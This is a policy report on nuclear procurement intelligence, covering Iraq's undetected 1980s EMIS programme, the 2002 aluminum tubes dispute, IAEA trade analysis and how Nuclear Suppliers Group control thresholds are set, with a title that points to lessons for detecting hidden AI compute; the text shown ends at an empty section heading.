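# Procurement intelligence in nuclear nonproliferation, the misreading of Iraq's aluminum tubes, and what both imply for detecting hidden AI compute

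## What is procurement intelligence, and what does a secret nuclear programme have to buy?

Procurement intelligence is the practice of inferring what a state or group is building from what it buys or tries to buy. Its main use so far has been in nuclear nonproliferation. National intelligence agencies search trade for signs of secret weapons work, and so does the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects declared nuclear material and looks for undeclared activity. Their record is mixed. Daniel Salisbury recounts in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) that in October 2003 US and Italian officials took thousands of centrifuge components off a ship bound for Libya, which gave them tangible proof of what the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had been selling. A year earlier, most US intelligence agencies had concluded from Iraq's orders for aluminum tubes that Baghdad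 was rebuilding a uranium enrichment programme. They were wrong, as a presidential commission found in the Iraq *Case Study* of its 2005 report. AI policy researchers have since taken an interest in the method. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a public database that would include shipping information on computing hardware.

Few countries can make everything that an enrichment plant or a reactor needs, so a government that wants one in secret has to order some of it abroad. Tarvainen (2009), then head of the IAEA's trade analysis unit, wrote in *Unfair Trade* that the agency works with suppliers because the developers of an undeclared programme must buy sensitive items on the open market, and the traces they leave there may give early warning. The buyer can lie to the supplier, the licensing office that may review the sale, the bank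 that moves the money, the shipper and the customs officers who record the goods, but can hardly do without them.

The premise weakens as a country's own industry improves. Salisbury notes that more centrifuge technology is now public and that more manufacturers can produce high-end dual-use parts, which leaves investigators with more firms to watch and gives some states less need to import. IAEA analysts therefore look beyond imports and search business directories to learn what each state's factories can make (Marinova 2014, *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities*).

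### Two routes to weapons material

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes how a state can either enrich natural uranium or irradiate uranium in a reactor and separate out the plutonium that forms. The study lists uranium ore and oxide as widely available, but the equipment for either route is harder to get.

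Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a weapon needs in high concentration, and it differs only slightly in mass from the rest. A gas centrifuge exploits this difference by spinning uranium gas at high speed inside a thin tube, the rotor, so that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. Each machine separates very little, so a plant links thousands of them. Salisbury puts the plant that Khan sold to Libya at 10,000 centrifuges and roughly a million parts. Large orders can therefore be a sign of a centrifuge programme, but they are weak evidence in the case of tubes, because rocket factories also buy those in bulk.

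Electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), a method from the 1940s, enriches uranium without rotors. Its machines, called calutrons, send a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply. The builder needs large magnets and a lot of electricity, which an analyst who watches only for centrifuge parts will miss.

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238, the bulk of its fuel, captures neutrons. A gas-cooled reactor with enough pure graphite in its core to slow the neutrons can run on natural uranium, so the state can skip enrichment. Workers must then dissolve the spent fuel behind heavy shielding and extract the plutonium chemically.

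| Route | Main purchases | Ordinary buyers of the same goods |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium, by gas centrifuge | Rotor tubes, bearings, magnets, vacuum equipment, power supplies, balancing machines, precision machine tools | Rocket, missile and aircraft makers; electronics plants; general engineering firms |
| Uranium, by EMIS | Large magnets, vacuum equipment, heavy power supplies | Research laboratories, heavy electrical industry |
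| Plutonium, by gas-cooled graphite reactor | Graphite, pumps, heat exchangers, chemical-processing equipment | Steelworks, power stations, chemical plants |

Most of these goods are dual-use items, which have ordinary industrial or military uses as well as nuclear weapons uses. Exporting states try to limit which goods need a licence by setting control parameters, which are thresholds for measurable properties such as strength or diameter, but a legitimate buyer may also want the stronger or more precise version. Before the 2003 war, for example, US agencies had reports that Iraq was trying to buy a magnet production line, but according to the *Case Study*, the sources behind those reports themselves tied the purchase to missiles.

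A single purchase is seldom conclusive, so analysts look for complementary purchases, the other parts and machines that the same project would also have to buy. US intelligence agencies reasoned this way about Iraq in the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of October 2002, their joint written judgment. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) lists the purchases the estimate relied on: magnets, high-speed balancing machines and machine tools, as well as the tubes.

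A government could also buy or steal finished weapons material, and then it would not need most of the items in the table. Before the war, US agencies thought Iraq would need five to seven years, with foreign help, to produce enough material for a weapon, but could have a crude weapon within a year if it got a significant quantity of material from abroad. Procurement intelligence is a way of finding production lines, and is much less useful for detecting smuggled plutonium.

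### Where the traces turn up

Suppliers are often the first to see signs of a secret programme, because a firm that makes specialised equipment knows its regular customers and notices when an unknown trading company asks for an odd quantity. Several governments pass such enquiries to the IAEA with their original details, though Marinova warns that the enquirer may not have adequately declared the end use, meaning what the item is actually for. An enquiry shows what somebody wanted and when, but not whether another firm filled the order after the first one refused.

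Licence applications add a named recipient and a stated end use, and officials can check both. But they cover only goods on a control list, and the applicant writes the description. Refusals are also useful information. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the exporting states that agree on common lists of controlled goods, tell one another about their refusals so that a buyer cannot simply try the next country. Tarvainen wrote that the IAEA did not regularly receive those notices in 2009.

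Customs services produce two kinds of evidence, seizures and trade statistics. A seizure gives engineers an object to measure, and US agencies obtained samples of the Iraqi tubes this way. But a seized item never reached the programme, and investigators can't tell from it how many earlier shipments got through. Trade statistics cover many more goods, but in less detail. They sort goods by the World Customs Organization's product codes, each of which can cover many items of no nuclear interest. The *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020* therefore estimates how likely the trade under each code is to be nuclear-relevant and maps only the highest-ranked codes.

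None of this reveals what the buyer intended, though intercepted messages and human agents sometimes can. In an intercepted message, a buyer may discuss the real customer or merely repeat the cover story to a seller. An agent inside the programme could in principle answer every question, but agents are scarce and may be misinformed or lying. The *Case Study* cites a 1998 US assessment in which some human sources reported that Iraq continued low-level theoretical weapons research and others reported that all nuclear-related activity had stopped.

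Inspectors can establish whether equipment is installed and running, which other sources of intelligence mostly cannot do. But they need access, and a government hiding a plant will not invite them to it.

One deal can also generate several reports. A supplier's tip, a licence application and an intercepted fax may all concern the same order, and a reader who counts them as three pieces of evidence will be far too confident. The commission criticised the US president's daily intelligence briefs because repeated reports on one topic gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from a single source.

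Buyers who want secrecy make each of these records less informative. A front company places an order to hide the real buyer, giving the supplier a plausible customer and purpose. Transshipment, or sending goods through an intermediate country, can hide their destination because the exporter's records may show only a sale to that country. Khan's network used Dubai as its hub and repackaged goods in free-trade zones, where, in Tarvainen's words, trade controls "may be minimal at best". The host government may be unable to report the shipments because it doesn't know about them.

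Yet brokers and hub ports also handle an enormous volume of legitimate trade, and a country under embargo has reason to disguise nearly everything it imports, including parts for conventional arms. A hidden buyer is therefore a good reason to investigate but poor evidence that the goods are for a nuclear programme.

### How the IAEA uses trade information

The IAEA came to this work late. Its inspections had developed around declared facilities, and before Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003 the agency had only weak indications of it and was unsure whether they mattered, according to Tarvainen. It set up a nuclear trade analysis unit in November 2004. In 2006 it began asking governments and companies to volunteer information about refused exports and unfilled enquiries, and by the end of 2007 it had approached about 20 states.

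The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) counts only around 150 reports a year of denied nuclear-related procurement enquiries, compared with some 700,000 entries in the accounts that states submit of their nuclear material. It also records that, after evaluation and verification, some information from third parties proved not credible and some proved accurate. When a report raises a concern, the agency first takes it up directly with the state.

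Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* follows Malin Ardhammar as she compares what a state has declared with public sources such as the UN's Comtrade database of international trade. She matches quantities, dates, places and the names of suppliers and recipients, and looks for outliers. Analysts monitor uranium and reactor parts regularly, and carbon fibre, lasers, mass spectrometers and pressure transducers case by case. An unexplained mismatch can lead to a written question or an inspection. Ardhammar describes the job as an attempt "to prove a negative", and a clean result is reassuring only to the extent that secret purchases would have shown up in those records.

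The IAEA also uses trade data to estimate how quickly each state could obtain weapons material. It works out the plausible paths for each state and how long each would take. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how experts from member states helped it define a model undeclared facility, including standard processing times and the essential equipment, industrial infrastructure and knowledge required. The agency classes a path as near term if the state could complete it in two years or less and as long term if it would take five years or more, and it inspects more often and more intensively where paths are short. *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* (Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues, 2021) explains that information on imports and industry feeds into these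 estimates. A lawful purchase can therefore change how closely the IAEA looks at a country, even if no one alleges that the buyer has a weapons programme. The 2025 report lists trade information among the agency's sources, along with satellite imagery, environmental samples and inspection results.

### Could it serve, was it meant to, did it arrive?

Whether an item could serve a nuclear programme is an engineering question, which specialists can often answer from a sample or a specification without knowing who ordered the item. In the dispute over Iraq's tubes, the agencies agreed that the tubes could be made into centrifuge rotors with some modification.

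Measuring an item cannot by itself show whether the buyer wanted it for that programme. The commission found that the consensus on what the tubes could do led many analysts to treat them as proof of what Iraq intended. It also noted that the reporting on magnets, balancing machines and machine tools gave no direct indication of a nuclear purpose.

A refused enquiry proves only that someone tried to buy the goods. Separate evidence is needed to show that goods arrived or were used. Even delivered goods may go unused. Salisbury writes that much of what Khan's network sent to Libya barely left its packing crates.

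Six organisations argued over the tubes, each with its own expertise:

- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the main US foreign intelligence service, held that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, took the CIA's side.
- The National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), a part of the US Army with recognised authority on conventional weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rocket bodies.
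- The Department of Energy (DOE), where most of the US government's nuclear expertise sits, thought rockets the likelier use.
- The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) agreed with DOE about the tubes and was alone in rejecting the estimate's wider claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.
- The IAEA, whose inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, also concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets.

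## Why did Iraq's purchases before 1991 not reveal its uranium enrichment programme?

Through the 1980s, Iraq bought thousands of tonnes of material in Europe, and equipment from as far away as the United States and Japan, for a uranium enrichment programme. No foreign intelligence service recognised the programme's size or main method, which inspectors uncovered in 1991 after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Western services had noticed some of the orders for gas centrifuges, but they missed electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), a 1940s method that uses large magnets, with which Iraq had made the most progress. US agencies remembered this mistake when they argued over the aluminum tubes in 2002.

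### A method that other states had given up

An EMIS machine works one batch at a time. Operators turn a uranium compound into vapour, charge the atoms and fire them through a vacuum between the poles of the magnet. Uranium-235 atoms are about 1.3 per cent lighter than uranium-238 atoms, so the magnet separates their paths only slightly, and they land a short distance apart in separate graphite pockets. The operators then shut the machine down, open it and recover the uranium chemically.

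American calutrons enriched uranium electromagnetically for the Hiroshima bomb, but they were hard to scale up. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, attribute this partly to the beam, which tends to spread as the current rises. The process also needs a lot of labour and wastes uranium. The United States switched to gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers, and after the war it declassified much of the calutron technology. Most states that enriched uranium later chose diffusion or centrifuges.

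Iraq committed to uranium enrichment after Israel bombed its French-built Osirak reactor in June 1981. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that Iraqi scientists finished comparing enrichment methods later that year. They ranked electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) first and diffusion second, and thought centrifuges too difficult for the time being. EMIS had no fast-moving parts, the open literature covered it well, Iraq could build the prototypes itself, and the main equipment was on no export control list. Iraq also had cheap hydroelectric power, much of it unused. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they later gave up on diffusion partly because they did not expect to get the supplies without attracting attention.

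The centrifuge programme began in 1987, when a rival group broke away from Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led the EMIS work. The group moved under Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who controlled Iraq's missile and arms factories.

### What Iraq bought, and who sold it

Iraq put its main EMIS plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, with room for 90 machines. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group that Albright founded, reconstructed the purchases in *EMIS Procurement*, published on exportcontrols.info.

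| Item | Bought abroad | Needed at Tarmiya | Sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft iron for magnets | 5,600 tonnes, of which 3,600 for Tarmiya | About 10,000 tonnes | Six European companies |
| Copper conductor for magnet coils | About 800 tonnes, of which 540 for production machines | Slightly more than 540 tonnes | Outokumpu, Finland |
| High-voltage power supplies | About 40 | Almost 1,500 | Seven firms in Germany, Denmark, Italy and the United States |
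| Vacuum pumps | Enough for the plant | The same | Firms in Germany, Switzerland and Japan |

Several of these sellers had a clue in their own files. A large west European foundry took an order from an Iraqi state electrical company for six iron pieces. At about the same time, another European company ordered 28 large pieces from the foundry, six of them to the same specifications as the Iraqi order. The foundry could have connected the two customers, but it was casting rough shapes for Iraqi workshops to finish, and these gave little hint that they were for a magnet.

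The copper was more revealing because it was a specialised hollow conductor, and Iraqi officials later told investigators that this had made them worry about the orders. Outokumpu apparently never voiced any suspicion.

Universal Voltronics, an American firm, agreed in December 1988 to sell Iraq six power supplies for about $1 million. An Iraqi letter gave the end use as radio-frequency equipment and high-voltage testing. The power supplies' general specifications were consistent with those uses, but five of the six also had the voltage stability that EMIS requires.

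The Yugoslav state company that built Tarmiya knew the site best, but its Iraqi client described the plant as a workshop for heavy military equipment. The Yugoslav engineers noticed that the Iraqi supervisor often had to consult somebody else, and concluded that a hidden company, probably west European, was supplying the technology. They could not re-enter buildings after handing them over, so they never saw the machines.

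Iraq relied less on bulk materials and more on people for its centrifuges. exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, which draws on German trial testimony and interviews, centres on H+H Metalform, a German maker of machines for forming thin-walled tubes. Iraq bought half of the firm in 1987. H+H sold Iraq a tube-forming machine and related equipment for 6.3 million Deutsche Marks and led Iraqi buyers to other suppliers, including the Swiss toolmaker Schaublin. In 1988 it also brought two veterans of the German centrifuge programme, Walter Busse and Bruno Stemmler, to Baghdad. Stemmler carried classified drawings that let Iraq move from a decades-old American design to a much better one.

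Iraqi buyers had a cover story for each visit. They told one German company that they needed valves to repair the bombed reactor, and told another that they wanted its aluminum tubes for the oil industry. Interatom, a German firm with centrifuge experience, trained about 20 Iraqis in 1989 and contracted to build what it understood to be a tube workshop.

### Which orders drew attention

By early 1990 Western governments knew a fair amount about Iraq's centrifuge buying. *Early Western Assessments*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes their view. Iraq had been seeking centrifuge parts in Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and France since at least mid-1988, and it already had confidential German design documents. Since Iraq had no nuclear power plants to fuel, governments concluded that it wanted uranium for weapons, but they thought the work was at an early stage.

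In DIA's *Talking points for briefing to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (1991), John Kriese, who headed the agency's nuclear energy division, recorded that officials had uncovered and stopped Iraqi attempts to buy centrifuge parts from German and Swiss sources in early 1990. Around the same time, a sting at Heathrow airport caught an Iraqi order for capacitors suited to firing nuclear detonators, which Kriese considered the first direct evidence of weapon design. Interatom cancelled a second round of training that year because the West German government had become suspicious.

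Other warnings had less effect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Used American-Built Plant to Develop A-Arms*, US intelligence agencies told senior officials as early as June 1989 that Matrix Churchill, a company near Cleveland, was a front in Iraq's arms-buying network. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* describes a German exporter's applications for US licences for machine tools and lasers. The exporter's Iraqi customer bought for the Scud missile programme, and German intelligence had reported in early 1984 that the exporter was suspected of selling enrichment equipment to Pakistan.

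Private individuals knew more than some governments. In September 1988 Stemmler asked a colleague for centrifuge documents and told him that Iraq or Iran was interested. The colleague refused and, by his own account, suggested they forget the conversation. Workers at H+H testified that they had talked over meals about their rotors being for uranium separation, though the firm's co-owner denies that he knew this at the time.

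None of these accounts mentions a government that questioned or stopped an order for EMIS.

### Why nobody recognised the EMIS orders

Davis and Kay, who both served on inspection teams in Iraq, blame a failure of imagination shared by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Few of them thought a state would revive calutrons, the machines used for electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), and some experts still found it hard to believe after inspectors began to see the evidence. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, a US intelligence assessment from June 1983, found no identifiable weapons programme when the EMIS work was about a year old. Its analysts discussed plutonium at length, suspected that Iraq was interested in laser enrichment, and thought that its chances of making weapons material depended critically on a foreign reactor. The released text does not mention EMIS, but large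 parts of it are blacked out.

At least one outsider, the physicist André Gsponer, claims to have concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen calutrons (Gsponer 2001, *Iraq's calutrons*). This is weak evidence that the agencies could have known, because he did not write his report until 1995 and Iraq did not formally decide to use calutrons until two years after the date he gives. It does suggest that the idea was not far-fetched to people who worked with accelerators.

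It is harder to tell how much the control lists of the time contributed. Iraq shopped for centrifuges and for EMIS in many of the same countries, and only the centrifuge orders alarmed anyone. That may have been because centrifuge goods were on the lists, or because analysts already had centrifuges in mind. Listing the EMIS parts would have produced licence applications for officials to examine, but it might not have stopped the sales. Davis and Kay found that Iraq had obtained controlled centrifuge goods, such as very strong maraging steel, in abundance from many Western suppliers. They leave open whether the quantities of uncontrolled EMIS parts should have raised questions, since any research laboratory could have bought the same parts in small numbers. Exporting states later closed part of the gap in the controls with a common list of dual-use goods.

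Domestic manufacturing only partly explains why Iraq's purchases did not reveal the programme. Iraq imported under three per cent of the power supplies needed for its enrichment plant at Tarmiya and planned to copy the rest, so no supplier saw an order on the scale of such a plant. But it bought more than a third of the plant's iron and nearly all of its copper abroad.

The same copper is evidence that Iraq did not escape notice mainly by splitting its orders. Iraqi officials did split them. Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official in the programme, told ISIS in an interview for *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* that the head of the atomic energy commission divided shopping lists among ministries and avoided buying related items from one company. This hid combinations of purchases that might have suggested a plant full of magnets.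 But one Finnish firm supplied copper for seven years, in an order that the Iraqis themselves thought risky, and nobody asked what it was for.

Poor sharing between governments probably mattered more for centrifuges than for EMIS, because the EMIS parts required no licences and so governments had no applications or refusals to exchange. The IAEA had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. Davis and Kay found no record that any member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had asked it for a special inspection in Iraq or given it data that warranted one. Davis and Kay also suspect that US sympathy during the war with Iran made things easier for Iraq.

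Iraq's arms build-up also helped hide the enrichment programme. H+H did supply Iraq's missile factories, so an official who saw a tube-forming machine on its way to Baghdad had a true explanation for it that did not involve uranium.

The strongest of these explanations seems to be that nobody was looking for EMIS, because this affected every kind of evidence. During the Gulf War, US forces identified Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory, although the amount of power it drew made little sense for either.

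### How inspectors found the programme

Tarmiya's importance became clear by accident. A US aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the site's largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment. Large air raids followed, on Tarmiya and on an identical site at Ash Sharqat in northern Iraq.

After the ceasefire, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its weapons programmes. Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 left out both of its electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) plants and its centrifuge sites, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation of IAEA reports. The first inspection team arrived in May and ruled out centrifuges and missiles at Tarmiya. It found more than a hundred one-megawatt transformers feeding a single building, which looked like the power supply for EMIS. While the team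 was in the country, a defector claimed to have been an electrical engineer on a huge EMIS project.

Overhead images showed Iraqi crews burying, digging up and moving large round objects. On 23 June inspectors tried to see them at a military site, but Iraq kept them out for three days, and by then the site was empty. On 28 June Kay's team arrived unannounced at a compound near Falluja. Some members watched from a water tower as about 100 trucks left by the back, while others drove around the site and photographed the convoy as Iraqi personnel fired shots. The Los Angeles Times (1992) called the magnet discs the first solid proof of the weapons programme. Iraq admitted to EMIS on 7 July.

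Inspectors obtained the purchasing records only after they had found the EMIS plant. In September they seized procurement and personnel files in central Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days before both sides agreed to copy the papers. Some 70,000 pages went to Vienna, where analysts began to work out who had sold Iraq which EMIS parts.

### How wrong the estimates were

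In 1989 and 1990, US intelligence knew of two Iraqi nuclear locations, and the target list at the start of the air war had two nuclear targets. Inspectors eventually identified more than twenty sites. Davis and Kay estimated that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

The forecasts of when Iraq might have a bomb were more accurate. A National Intelligence Estimate of November 1989 predicted that Iraq could have one in the mid-to-late 1990s with foreign help, while the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy thought the late 1990s was the earliest possible date. After the war, Davis and Kay judged that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a weapon. But Albright, who studied Iraq's monthly progress reports, found that only eight of the 90 Tarmiya machines were in place, and that in their best month they ran at about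 five per cent of their design output. He thought Iraq could not have made enough uranium for a weapon at Tarmiya before 1992 or 1993, and probably not until a year or two after that.

Iraq had one faster option, which required almost no purchases. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was already in the country under IAEA inspection. US analysts considered that possibility in November 1990.

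### The fear of missing it twice

The main lesson US agencies took from 1991 was that Iraq had fooled them. According to the *Case Study*, analysts learned that the programme went far beyond anything an intelligence service had assessed, and this shaped their judgments for the next decade. In 1994 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, the interagency group for foreign nuclear programmes, agreed that Iraq was determined to rebuild in secret. It expected Iraq to choose centrifuges this time and to try hard to hide them. By 1997 the committee still had no firm evidence that Iraq had begun rebuilding, but it would not rule it out.

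The *Case Study* calls it reasonable to start by suspecting that Iraq was hiding something. It criticises analysts because, remembering Iraq's earlier deceptions, they came to treat contrary evidence as a sign of more concealment, as most of them did with the tubes in 2002.

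## How do export control lists decide which goods to watch?

An exporter normally needs a licence only for goods on a control list, so the list largely determines which sales require an application that officials can review. Iraq's EMIS orders in the 1980s required no applications because no list covered the goods. The main nuclear lists today come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose 48 member governments apply them through their own laws. For most dual-use goods, the members have to choose a measurable threshold. That threshold affects how much ordinary trade their officials must check and how much equipment useful to a weapons programme they never hear about.

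### From India's test to the dual-use list

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970. Article III.2 forbids members to supply non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, unless IAEA safeguards (inspections and accounting checks) apply (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). From 1971, a group of suppliers led by Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, met in Vienna to agree on which equipment the phrase covered.

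In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Canada had sold India the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water, which slows neutrons in such reactors. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* includes a record of Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, telling the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards were also "lousy". His staff proposed either a large, publicised conference or a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states, and he chose the meeting. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met in London in 1975. In 1978 the IAEA published the group's guidelines as INFCIRC/254.

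The group then stopped meeting for more than a decade. Its members disagreed about what to do next, including whether to demand safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. According to the National Security Archive, the United States meanwhile pressed other members, case by case, to block dual-use sales to nuclear programmes in countries such as Pakistan.

Iraq's nuclear program led the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to meet again. The group's own history, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes an unnamed NPT member that bought dual-use items outside the guidelines and used them to build items that the guidelines did cover. At Warsaw in 1992 the group adopted a second list, for dual-use goods, which has 67 categories according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The current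 list covers electromagnetic separators and high-power and high-voltage direct-current power supplies. Its materials section still has no entry for soft iron or copper, the bulk materials used in Iraq's electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) plant.

### A list for nuclear equipment and a list for everything else

The 1978 guidelines became Part 1 of INFCIRC/254, and the dual-use guidelines became Part 2. Members call the Part 1 list the trigger list because selling anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country. It covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and their specialised parts. Officials decide whether an item belongs there by asking whether it was especially designed or prepared for nuclear work. The entries are examples, so an unlisted item can still qualify. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023),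 a supplier should approve a sale only after the receiving government has formally ruled out any use in a nuclear explosive.

Asking what a good was designed for would help little with a precision lathe, which is the same machine whether it cuts centrifuge parts or aircraft parts. Members therefore describe Part 2 goods by properties an engineer can measure. The IAEA circular describes this list as definitive and narrowly worded, limited to items that are "significant" and "controllable". The conditions of sale are also lighter than for Part 1. The supplier should obtain a statement of how and where the buyer will use the goods, and an assurance that they will not be used for a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded fuel-cycle facility, such as an enrichment plant or reactor.

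Frequency changers can fall under either part. These devices alter the frequency of an electricity supply so that a motor turns at a chosen speed. A unit designed for gas centrifuges falls under Part 1, and a general-purpose unit with sufficient performance falls under Part 2. Exporters can sell a weaker general-purpose unit without a licence unless some other rule applies.

### How to read an entry

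An entry in Part 2 names an item, gives one or more control parameters, and specifies whether the goods must meet all of them or only one. Notes underneath define terms and exclude ordinary products. The figures below are from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023).

| Item and entry | Control parameters | Notes |
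|---|---|---|
| Aluminum alloys (2.C.1) | Capable of an ultimate tensile strength of 460 megapascals (MPa) or more at 20 °C, and in the form of tubes or solid cylinders more than 75 mm in outside diameter | Covers the alloy before or after heat treatment |
| Maraging steel (2.C.11) | Capable of an ultimate tensile strength of 1,950 MPa or more at 20 °C | Covers the steel before or after heat treatment; excludes pieces with no dimension above 75 mm |
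| Frequency changers (3.A.1) | Multiphase output of 40 volt-amperes or more, and operation at 600 hertz or more, and frequency control better than 0.2 per cent | Covers a unit built into another machine only if it would still meet the parameters once removed |

Ultimate tensile strength is the greatest pulling force per unit of cross-sectional area that a material can withstand before it breaks. It matters for centrifuges because a rotor made of stronger material can spin faster without bursting. Maraging steel is a very strong, low-carbon steel that manufacturers harden by heating.

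The words "capable of" extend the entry to metal that is still soft when it leaves the mill. Manufacturers often buy an alloy soft because it is easier to shape, then harden it. If the entry covered only metal that was already strong, a supplier could legally sell soft metal, without a licence, to a buyer who could harden it in a furnace.

The IAEA published a consolidated revision of Part 2 on 21 April 2026, with the changes that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In a presentation that May, the group listed only one change from 2025 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). It affected turboexpanders, which are machines used in making heavy water. Members adjusted the temperature range to match how the machines run and added helium to the gases covered.

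The three thresholds in the table still appear to apply. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025) lists six entries that the UK would amend to follow the group, none of which covers aluminum, maraging steel or frequency changers. Aalto University's *Summary of amendments to Annex 1 in November 2025* (2025), which covers the European Union's list, shows no change to the two nuclear entries for metals.

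### Testing an 81 mm tube

The tubes that Iraq tried to buy before the 2003 war were 81 mm in outside diameter and made of 7075-T6 aluminum. The number 7075 identifies an alloy of aluminum with zinc, and T6 is a heat treatment that hardens it. An official checking such a tube against the aluminum entry needs to establish three things:

- **Form.** The entry covers tubes and solid cylinders, and this is a tube.
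- **Diameter.** The tube measures 81 mm, and the limit is anything above 75 mm.
- **Strength.** Metal of this type typically has an ultimate tensile strength of about 570 MPa, well above 460.

The tube meets every condition, so an exporter in a member state needs a licence. The exporter would still need one if the mill delivered the tube unhardened, at a strength of roughly 230 MPa, because heat treatment could bring the metal above the threshold. The entry would not cover a flat plate of 7075, a common aircraft material, or the casing of a 70 mm rocket, even if the casing were made of the same alloy.

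Customs officers cannot test a tube's strength at the port, and the paperwork may give only the name of the alloy. The Serbian Customs Administration (2020) publishes a table of about 200 pages that matches alloys with the control entries that might apply to them. Its title includes the word "potentially" because whether an item is controlled also depends on its shape and size.

An analyst can infer little about a buyer's purpose from the need for a licence. Rocket makers also want strong, light tubes, because a casing has to hold the pressure of burning propellant without weighing much. An order for 81 mm rocket bodies would need a licence, and so would an order for 81 mm rotors. The aluminum entry sets no limits on wall thickness, length or surface finish, which engineers would need to examine to judge how well a tube would work as a rotor. The agencies' dispute over Iraq's tubes centered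 on such details.

A licensing officer has to consider more than the list entry. The group's guidelines include factors such as whether the goods suit the stated end use, whether that use makes sense for the buyer, and whether the buyer has taken part in clandestine procurement. If a rocket factory not under embargo applied for these tubes, the answer to the first two questions would be yes. The officer would then have to find out whether the factory was telling the truth about how it would use them.

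### Where to put the threshold

If the members lowered the strength threshold for aluminum from 460 MPa to 300, the entry would cover 6061-T6, a common structural alloy with a strength of about 310 MPa. Officials would then receive applications for masts, pipes and machine frames, mostly from buyers with no interest in uranium, and would have less time for the applications that needed attention. If the members raised the threshold to 600 MPa, hardly any ordinary aluminum tube would need a licence, but neither would tubes like Iraq's, which the US agencies agreed could be made into rotors.

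No single number avoids both problems, so members combine several. The diameter and shape conditions let most strong aluminum through without a licence. Until 2023, the entry for carbon-fibre and other composite tubes stopped at an inside diameter of 400 mm, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group had already raised the maximum centrifuge diameter in Part 1 from 400 mm to 650 mm after a review in 2010–2013. The group explains that members then extended the composite-tube entry to match, and added a maximum wall thickness of 12 mm so that it would cover only thin-walled tubes.

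Members also write exceptions for products they do not want to control. The robot entry excludes robots specially designed for jobs such as spraying paint on cars. The laser entries exclude the carbon dioxide lasers commonly used in industry for cutting and welding, and the beryllium entry excludes emeralds. A maker can sell a powerful frequency changer with software that limits its speed, so governments consider such limits when they decide whether a unit meets the parameters. The list separately covers software and encryption keys that would unlock the full performance.

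Governments can also reduce the licensing workload by exempting some destinations. Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Understandings Reached at the 2005, 2012, and 2013 Nuclear Suppliers* (2014) quotes a US rule that removed licence requirements for certain nuclear-related goods going to seven newer NSG members: Croatia, Estonia, Iceland, Lithuania, Malta, Mexico and Serbia. The exemption is sensible if those countries control their own exports well. But exporters no longer file an application for each of those sales, so an analyst later tracing a shipment through one of the seven has one fewer record to search.

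### Unlisted goods and refused orders

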